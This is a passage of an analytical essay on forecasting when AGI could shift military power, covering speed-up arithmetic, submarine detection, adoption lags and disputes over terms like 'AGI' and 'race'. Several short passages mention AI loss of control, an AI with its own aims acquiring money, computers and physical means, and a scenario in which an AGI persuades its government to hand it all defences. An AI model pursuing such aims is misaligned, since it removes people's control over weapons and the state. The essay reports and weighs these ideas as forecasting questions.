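Very little evidence exists about the speed-ups. Pruet and colleagues quote two statements to show the range that national leaders hear. Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI might slow science down if better predictions keep researchers loyal to flawed theories. Microsoft's chief executive wants to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. In the formula, his goal is a speed-up (*s*) of 10, and the slowdown Kapoor and Narayanan warn about is an *s* below 1. If *s* were 0.5, a five-year stage would take ten years.

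People who doubt that AI will matter much to science point out that research has become less productive as the number of papers has grown, and that models still have basic weaknesses. Those who expect acceleration cite models that predict experimental results better than people do, and hope for larger gains once AI can connect separate fields and recheck old results. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger, but they find very few measurements of the effect and no sound way to project it.

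The best-measured speed-up is inside AI companies. If METR's factor of two for Anthropic also applied to a military's technology and organisation stages, the invented example would give 2041 instead of 2046, but it might not apply. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's researchers can test experimental tools in one day instead of several. It also reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that people often have to correct work that looks finished. All of this is software work at firms whose staff build the tools, so it is weak evidence of how fast AI could help a navy rewrite its doctrine, and weaker still for shipyards.

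In the ChinaTalk interview, Horowitz said that if AGI amounted to 10,000 tireless Einsteins, the breakthroughs could include materials that make aircraft harder to see on radar, batteries good enough for laser weapons, and better ways to find submarines. He added that it is difficult to know in advance which of them would come and when. Forecasters therefore can't date a particular weapon just by predicting a large speed-up in science as a whole.

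### Submarine detection at ten times the speed

Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. The next ten years would then bring a hundred years of ordinary progress, so by 2040 sensing would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first deploys, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level expected when that submarine retires, which implies retirement around 2080. The United States, two other NATO countries and Russia all rely on nuclear-missile submarines being hard to find.

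The result depends on the tenfold speed-up. The other rows below apply the same arithmetic to smaller speed-ups, including the factors of two and three from METR's range for Anthropic.

| Speed of research from 2030 | Level of science in 2040 | Year in which science reaches its expected 2080 level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2040 | 2080 |
| Twice as fast | 2050 | 2055 |
| Three times as fast | 2060 | 2047 |
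| Ten times as fast | 2130 | 2035 |

Even a doubling would be a serious problem for the Navy, because the submarines would still have 25 years of service left when they faced the sensors of 2080. Planners who order equipment to last forty years have reason to worry about this even if they don't expect superintelligence.

These dates are for scientific knowledge, however, and a navy also needs sensors in the water. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a usable detector takes 20 years of research at the normal rate, then five years to build into naval operations and eight to manufacture and lay the sensors. The system would be ready in 2063 at the normal rate, or in 2045 if research went ten times faster. That saves 18 years, but the 13 years of work after the research would take just as long.

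If sea trials that AI cannot shorten make up a fifth of the 20 years of research, they still take four years. Speeding up everything else tenfold cuts the other 16 years to 1.6, so the research as a whole goes only about 3.6 times faster and the system is ready around 2049. Pruet and colleagues mention superconductors, which can be extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull but are difficult to use in the field because they need very low temperatures. AI is beginning to help the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

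States with submarines would also do research. If AI speeds up research on hiding submarines as much as research on finding them, both sides could make a century of progress without changing which is easier. Finding submarines would not by itself give a state a decisive strategic advantage over a rival that kept nuclear missiles on land. It could still shift the military balance, since a government that no longer trusted its submarines might put its other forces on higher alert.

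### Converting AGI into power

The formula assumes that every stage eventually finishes. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes warns that one stage, converting AGI into wealth, power and influence, could prove unworkable in some cases. He assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and argues that neither the United States nor China would dominate automatically by having it. The state that had AGI would need to apply it to specific tasks, and the AI would have to do those tasks at a competitive cost.

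Cost can make the useful date much later than the capability date. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's median researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October 2026, and that the top tenth spent at least $23,000. The median comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, which OpenAI evidently thinks the research is worth. An army might not pay that much to help each logistics officer, at least until prices fell, but it might pay far more for a single plan that could decide a war.

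A chance that conversion never works also changes the median date, the year by which a military use of AGI is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a particular use will prove unworkable. The median is then the year by which about 71% of the successful cases have happened, since 0.5 divided by 0.7 is about 0.71. If success, when it comes, is equally likely in each year from 2030 to 2050, the median moves from 2040 to about 2044. If the chance of failure is more than half, there is no median date, and asking the forecaster for one will produce a misleading answer.

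Stokes describes five ways in which AGI could affect the competition between the United States and China: new military capabilities, economic growth, influence over the world's information, loss of control of the AI, and political effects at home. Each would have its own lag. Faster growth could eventually pay for a larger navy, for example, but the ships would appear many years after the money. Loss of control might affect the competition without the state first having to turn AI into military power.

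### What the formula leaves out

The formula's largest simplification is that it uses a single capability date. Joshi, on ChinaTalk, divides military AI into insight (finding tanks in satellite images, for example), autonomy (steering a drone) and decision support (coordinating a battle). Software for the first two is already in use, but nobody has publicly shown AI that can run a campaign, so each use needs its own calculation. If one new use became possible every year from 2028 to 2037, and each took 18 years to integrate, the changes would arrive one at a time from 2046 to 2055, with no single date for the whole shift. Stokes acknowledges that AGI's emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable", in which case governments could not use it as a starting point.

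Pruet and colleagues contrast gradual improvement with abrupt jumps, and add a third case of "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas. They give the example of operations that work as traps, where a move looks good to an opponent who doesn't think far enough ahead to see where it leads. If one side's AI can reliably look eight decisions ahead and the other's only six, the first can set traps seven decisions deep that the second cannot see. Even if progress is smooth, a small improvement in planning depth might then make a whole class of operations possible at once. Whether real wars contain many such traps is uncertain, since enemy reactions and bad information spoil long chains of moves.

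Expectations about how suddenly AI will advance could also affect the date. Pruet and colleagues reason, much as Horowitz does, that a lagging state is more likely to attack its rival's AI projects if it expects an abrupt and decisive jump than if it expects the benefits to arrive slowly. A successful attack would delay the capability, so a widely believed forecast of a sudden jump might contribute to a delay that makes the forecast wrong.

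The stages can also overlap. A force that began all three when the capability appeared would finish when the longest one did, in 2036 instead of 2046. It could start even earlier by building drones and data links before the software was good enough to use them fully, as the Pentagon is doing. The speed-up is also unlikely to stay constant. If it began at 1 and doubled every two years, ten years' work would take a little over four years. Both corrections bring the date forward, so for someone who expects a normal lag, the plain sum is an upper estimate unless a stage stalls.

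A shift in the military balance depends on two dates, one for each great power. If the United States gets the capability in 2028 and takes 18 years to integrate it, while China gets it a year later and takes 14, China finishes in 2043 and the United States in 2046. Horowitz worries about this outcome, in which American companies make the breakthrough but China benefits first. The balance would favour China for three years, and a forecast that gave only the American capability date would miss this. If AI made every stage of integration ten times faster for both sides, the United States would finish in late 2029 and China about seven months later. Speeding up adoption equally for both sides therefore makes a lead in capability matter more, which is one reason people who hold the actor view care so much about who is first.

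The dates also don't show whether a lead would be long enough to use. Seven months might be enough for a cyberattack but would be far too short to build a fleet. If research ran at ten times its normal speed, though, those seven months would produce almost six years of ordinary scientific progress. A decisive strategic advantage would need a lead large enough to overcome nuclear deterrence and long enough to act on before the rival caught up, and the formula doesn't guarantee that such a lead ever occurs.

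The formula does not cover an AI with its own aims, which would have no adoption lag but would still have to obtain computers, money and some means of acting in the physical world. Historians can say how long navies took to adopt radio, but there is no comparable record for estimating how long an AI would take to obtain these things.

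## Where the two sides talk past each other

Forecasters who have different events in mind can argue at length without contradicting each other. Schneider and Horowitz came close to this in early 2025 on ChinaTalk, Schneider's podcast. Schneider asked which "AI eval" (a test of what a model can do) would convince Horowitz that AI was the next stealth bomber or nuclear weapon. Horowitz replied that "AI is a general purpose technology, not a specific widget," and that people looking for the AI version of the bomb were missing the point.

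Schneider's question is modeled on the atomic bomb. In July 1945 American scientists tested a device in New Mexico, and three weeks later the United States destroyed a city with another. A single device produced the military effect, and one test showed that it worked. Horowitz assumes that no single AI device has a comparable effect. In his account, a general-purpose technology affects military power directly, when electricity or the combustion engine lets an army do something new, and indirectly, when a richer economy can pay for more weapons. He adds that nobody yet knows whether a country's security gains rise in proportion to how advanced its AI is.

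Schneider didn't ask about AI as a strategic actor, and Horowitz didn't address it. His reply works well against someone looking for a superweapon, but an AI able to plan and run a campaign would be neither a widget like a bomber nor much like electricity. People could also test it, much as the US Air Force tested planning software against its own staff.

Schneider did not defend the comparison with the bomb. He said that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wasn't grappling with how hard it is to do the science or to get armed forces to adopt the results. Schneider's own test was whether breakthroughs in materials science go into weapons. That test would not distinguish the two views, because Horowitz also expects an enabling technology to produce gains such as a better stealth coating. Later in the interview, while discussing Chinese espionage, Horowitz said that a legitimate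 argument should be falsifiable. By that standard, some possible observation should also count against the claim that AI is a general-purpose technology, but his reply to Schneider did not include one.

### Present systems and future ones

Some of the confusion comes from the word "AI", which can mean software that armed forces already use or systems that nobody has built. Lonergan limits her essay to "the extant state of technology". She contrasts her caution with the argument of Hendrycks and colleagues, who write about a superintelligence that does not exist yet. Both could be right, because they are writing about different systems.

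People can also mean different things by today's AI. Joshi's main example of military autonomy is the drone that steers itself over the last stretch to its target. Pruet and colleagues exclude "late-phase targeting" and image recognition because they are interested in general systems that plan, reason and coordinate. Both use the word "AI" throughout, but they have very little subject matter in common.

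Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, told Pruet and colleagues in an interview that decision-makers hear both that "this will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". The claims no longer contradict each other once each is dated, because the first is about a system that somebody might build and the second fits early chatbots, which often got such sums wrong. Decision-makers still have to judge how many years separate the two systems, and no definition can settle that.

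The term "AGI" causes the same trouble. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson uses it for "an artificial intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive abilities of humans", which most researchers would call superintelligence. Under OpenAI's charter, a system only has to outperform people at most economically valuable work to count as AGI. So when OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra probably marked the onset of AGI, a reader of Zweibelson could have thought the company was claiming far more than it was.

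One of Lonergan's arguments would make the difference between present and future systems matter less. She observes that even people who believe in superintelligence describe it by its effects on other things, such as hacking, bioweapons and robotics, which makes it sound like one more enabling technology. But a human general also affects a war only through troops, ships and aircraft, and nobody calls the general an enabling technology. The two sides disagree about who chooses what the weapons do, and Lonergan's observation doesn't settle that.

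### "If AGI arrives"

People often mistake a claim about what would follow from AGI for a prediction that AGI is coming. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal reports that many leaders of AI companies expect models to keep improving predictably as developers add data and computing power. If this holds, he says, superintelligence could be three to five years away, and "That would transform geopolitics". A reader who remembers only that phrase will think he is predicting superintelligence, but he does not endorse the leaders' expectation, and he says at the outset that AI's influence depends on which course the technology takes.

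Chorev and Predd (2025) say there is no way of knowing how AI will develop, although their title, *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, sounds like a forecast. They want leaders to be ready to adapt whether they are "bullish or bearish". As evidence, they cite the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, each of which forced a president to abandon his priorities. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest versions of them. Someone who thinks AGI unlikely could accept this advice, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

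The 2025 essay *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* takes the opposite position. "Racing toward a myth is not sound policy," it says, and it urges the United States to concentrate on adopting the AI it has. This answers people who want a crash programme to build AGI, but not Chorev and Predd, who are asking for contingency plans. The essay itself says that officials shouldn't stop thinking about AGI.

Listeners can mistake a conditional forecast for an overall one. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of AGI within five years, and a 60% chance that, if it arrives, one great power will attack another's data centres. The chance of an attack by this route is 6%. A listener who remembers only the 60% will overestimate her forecast tenfold. Another might object that such an attack is very unlikely, but the forecaster already thinks so. They would disagree only if the listener gave a different figure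 for the 10% or the 60%.

### What "transformation" refers to

Joshi told Schneider and Horowitz that people interested in "transformative applications" should look at decision support. He meant software that combines Russian phone records, satellite pictures and radar images so that Ukrainian commanders can act faster than their enemy. Schneider suggested that Amodei might call this "weak sauce", because Amodei was talking about "an entirely new paradigm". Horowitz used the phrase "game changer" for autonomy that defeats jamming and shortens drone pilot training.

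The three were describing different events. Horowitz's game changer is a new capability that front-line units already use. Joshi's transformation would require an army to connect its sensors, headquarters and weapons on a wide scale. The new paradigm that Schneider attributed to Amodei is closer to a decisive strategic advantage. So Joshi can say AI is transforming war in Ukraine, and a reader of Amodei can say the transformation has not begun, without either being wrong about Ukraine.

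The word "race" has a similar problem. Geopolitics of AGI's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* lists at least five races between the United States and China: to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to bring it into the economy while managing the disruption, and to shape the technology the rest of the world uses, plus a "race to the bottom". The United States might be slightly ahead in the sprint for AGI, but its position in the other four is far more precarious. Two officials could agree about all five and still disagree about who is winning "the AI race".

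In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk on the Pentagon, Mark Beall separates two races. One is the contest between great powers, in which AI is a new factor, and the other is humanity's race towards superintelligence. "Conflating these races invites catastrophe," he says, and he wants the United States to dominate the first without causing a disaster in the second. The distinction makes discussion clearer but may be hard to apply. Both races draw heavily on the same companies, chips and general models, so a government that speeds up one will probably speed up the other.

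### Slow adoption as a limit or as unused potential

Nearly everyone agrees that organisations have been slow to put AI to use, but the two sides draw opposite conclusions from this. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* cites industry surveys in which 88% of pilot projects never reach production, and a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that firms will scrap 40% of their AI agent projects by 2027. Like Ding and Dafoe, it compares AI with electricity. On this view, adoption limits what AI can do, and a more capable model would face the same limit.

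Pruet and colleagues also use the history of electricity. They estimate that the United States has more than five million specialised chips working on AI, which could produce in one day several times as much text as all the books ever written. This capacity has not yet changed the foundations of national power. They say that either AI is not capable enough or people "have not yet found the right methods" for using it. They suggest that our understanding of how to use AI may lag behind its potential, as it did with electricity in factories. In their argument, slow adoption means that a large gain may be available to whoever works out how to use AI well.

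In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig is alarmed by slow adaptation. He thinks it leaves the national security establishment unprepared and that officials need to "get out of bed". As an example of slowness at the Pentagon, Horowitz said he and his colleagues had to give Congress more than 40 briefings to move 0.05% of the defence budget into several thousand cheap autonomous systems. He sees this as evidence that the budget system can't keep up with the technology or with China. Somebody who thinks AI is overrated could just as well cite the briefings as evidence that its effects will be slow.

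The two readings differ more clearly over a Royal Air Force forecast. Joshi reported that the RAF does not expect an autonomous fighter aircraft to be viable before 2040. Horowitz guessed that armed forces were underestimating how quickly AI would improve, but might be right about how long it takes to design and field an aircraft. On his account, the date could be correct even if the software were ready years earlier. In that case, an enabler theorist would say the forecast had been right, while an actor theorist would point to the years when the software was ready but had no aircraft to fly.

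The two sides agree about the present but disagree about whether better AI could itself remove the obstacles to its adoption. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread once it exists. An AI that could clean up a firm's messy data might rescue some of the failed pilot projects, but it could do little about managers who won't give up authority.

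### Two attempts at a shared vocabulary

Several people from the opposing camps have tried to find out how much they would still disagree if they defined their terms carefully. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did, at a pace set by obstacles to adoption. The essay is not about war, but it shares the premises of the enabler view. In a later guide to the essay, published on their website of the same name, they warn that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

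In July 2025, Kapoor attended a two-day workshop at CSET with the researcher Nicholas Carlini and one of the *AI 2027* writers. They looked for near-term points on which the two sides strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* writers revised until they were satisfied with it. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

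The two sides first agreed to define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate with other AIs at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. Kapoor and Narayanan thereby accepted the actor side's conditional claim, at least for the economy, and the actor side accepted that the history of earlier technologies is a fair guide to the years before strong AGI.

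They also agreed that AI systems would probably soon match human experts on most existing benchmarks, but might still fail in 2029 at simple requests such as booking a flight to Paris. They agreed that nobody should give current AIs autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making, and that AI would be at least as important as the internet. *AI 2027* treated that comparison as a minimum, since it forecast that far more powerful AI would follow very quickly.

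The remaining disagreement is large and concerns facts. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They doubt that a laboratory can build strong AGI simply by training larger models, because AGI would need real-world experience, which accumulates slowly. *AI 2027* judged it more likely than not that companies would automate AI research and reach superintelligence within ten years. The AI Futures Project calls its biggest disagreement with Kapoor and Narayanan "paradigmatic", but it also forecasts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, which events could prove wrong.

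The two sides already agree on less than they did in November 2025. Both then thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and the three *AI 2027* writers had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. The AI Futures Project's update a year later gave a substantial chance of comparable AI before 2028. The definition of strong AGI still works, and it makes their new disagreement easier to see.

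The description of AI before strong AGI may also need changing. The group wrote in Asterisk that such AI would mostly function as a tool and could not operate autonomously for long periods. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents kept up an attack on another company for three days, although none of them could do everything a top expert can. Three days is short compared with a war, and the *AI 2027* writers had said in a note that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI. For military forecasting, what people delegate to a system may be a better dividing line than whether it matches the best humans at everything.

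In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman sort the assumptions behind American AI policy instead of defining its terms. They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged", meaning impressive but uneven and eventually limited. They also ask whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

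Policies that look contradictory can make sense under different assumptions about AI and China. If superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, and China is racing for it, Sullivan and Feldman think Washington might have to consider a new Manhattan Project. If it is possible but easy to copy, a single national champion would provide little security because others would soon have whatever it built. Washington would do better to strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons while continuing its research. If AI's capabilities are bounded, the technology is hard to copy, and China is racing, the two countries face a long innovation race with lower stakes. People who want to put most resources into frontier AI usually assume that breakthroughs compound and are hard to copy, whereas those who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite.

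Sullivan and Feldman recognise that the three answers are not independent. China's decision to race will depend partly on how easy it thinks catching up will be, and they expect China to start racing overnight if the United States reaches superintelligence. Multiplying three separate estimates therefore does not give the probability of a particular world.

Sullivan and Feldman's scheme covers only part of the military dispute. None of their questions is about how quickly armed forces would adopt AI, though the dates in the previous section depended heavily on this. They discuss loss of human control as a risk to manage within several of the worlds, so two worlds that differ only in whether the AI has its own aims count as one. Adding questions about adoption speed and the AI's aims would make 32 worlds. They accept that one could add more questions, though busy officials would then be less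 likely to use the scheme.

### Disagreements that definitions do not remove

One of the experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed doubted that better information would settle much. "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap," this person said, meaning that leaders know the facts about AI but do not feel how much they matter. Pruet and colleagues therefore recommend places where commanders can safely experiment and train with the technology. This reasoning holds only if the unconvinced are mistaken and experience will change their minds. A commander who spent a week with a model that invented its sources might end up less convinced. Working with a current model also cannot give anyone experience of AGI. The paper comes from OpenAI, which sells such models, though Pruet and colleagues report that nobody they interviewed claimed to be able to predict the future.

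The clearest disagreement about facts is between Lindsay and the three *AI 2027* writers. In an essay published 12 days after the joint statement, Lindsay put the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero. The three writers had median dates no later than 2035, so each thought AGI by 2041 was at least as likely as not. Their definitions differ a little, because Lindsay requires one system that exceeds people in every area of cognition, while strong AGI only has to match the best people at virtually everything. Lindsay's stricter definition could lower the probability somewhat, but hardly from an even chance to approximately zero.

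Part of Lindsay's essay rests on misreading *AI 2027*, a story about what could happen, as a prediction of what would. He compares AGI forecasts to religious prophecy and mocks technologists who say that a godlike machine will arise in 2027. *AI 2027* had just described its scenario as plausible but faster than its writers expected.

Lindsay's strongest evidence for muddled thinking comes from a book on AI by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and others, who write both that AI will be "a key determinant of order" and that it is a destabilising force. He invokes the logical rule that anything follows from a contradiction. If P and not-P are both true, then "P or Q" is true for any Q because P is true, and since not-P is also true, Q must be true. Forecasters who contradict themselves can therefore derive any future they like. The rule is sound, but it applies only to someone who asserts both statements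 together. One of the passages he quotes says that humanity will either lose control or submit to a single dominant power, which are alternatives and don't contradict each other. His criticism is stronger if he means that a theory compatible with every outcome doesn't predict any.

Lindsay also argues from motive. Stories about a race with China for superintelligence win customers for AI companies and budgets for defence contractors. This is a good reason to discount what those companies say about their products, but it doesn't show that their claims are false. It also doesn't explain the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Lindsay quotes too and who wants an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. Lindsay's own worries are about ordinary failures, such as officers who lose the ability to think and write without AI, long wars that AI fails to win, and a financial crisis if investment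 in AI collapses. Someone who sees AI as an autonomous strategic actor could share all these worries and still disagree with him about AGI.

Weisiger disagrees with the actor view on a different point. He grants AGI for the sake of argument but still expects limited military gains. Fearon does the same when writing on nuclear deterrence in the volume edited by Mitre and colleagues, who let each contributor define AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan, by contrast, doubt that strong AGI will come soon but accept that it would upend normal life. The table shows why speaking of two sides is misleading.

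| Writers | Is AGI likely soon? | What would follow if it came? |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsay | No, the chance is near zero even by 2041 | He rejects the supposition |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | No | Things would not be normal at all |
| Weisiger | He does not claim to know | Smaller military gains than most people expect |
| Zweibelson | Yes, within a decade | A contest for the future of civilisation |
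| AI Futures Project | Yes, probably | A lead of months could be decisive |

A person's profession does not determine which side they take. Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, co-wrote the theory that compares AI to electricity. Zweibelson, who writes for a Marine Corps press, imagines an American AGI persuading its government in May 2030 to let it run all the country's defences. Within hours, it and its Chinese counterpart wreck each other and the technology that people depend on. Yet he also says that when today's models work alongside a doctoral student, "AI is an enabler". Schmidt's emphasis changed within a few months. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* reports that he said in early summer 2025 that AI wasn't hyped enough, and later that people had become too obsessed with superintelligence.

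Zweibelson sorts the debate into three "tribes". His "boomers" deny that AI will ever be more than a useful tool under human control, his "doomers" expect catastrophe, and his "groomers" hope that careful preparation will lead to paradise. The labels mix beliefs about facts with attitudes. A "boomer" may believe either that progress will stall or that people will keep control, which are separate claims. Horowitz fits none of the tribes, since he has long been "extremely bullish" about AI in defence but doubts that AGI will arrive in a single moment. War on the Rocks describes one camp more usefully, as sceptics who think AGI is decades away if it comes at all, because that is a forecast that could turn out wrong.

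Separating the chance of AGI from its effects also shows that people who agree on a forecast can have opposite reasons for it. Suppose one analyst sees a 5% chance of AGI by 2035 and an 80% chance that AGI would give some state a decisive strategic advantage. Another sees an 80% chance of AGI by 2035 and a 5% chance that it would be decisive. Both forecast a 4% chance of a decisive advantage through AGI by 2035, so they might think they agreed. If a company then built something that both accepted as AGI, the first analyst would have to raise the estimate from 4% to 80%, and the second only from 4% to 5%.
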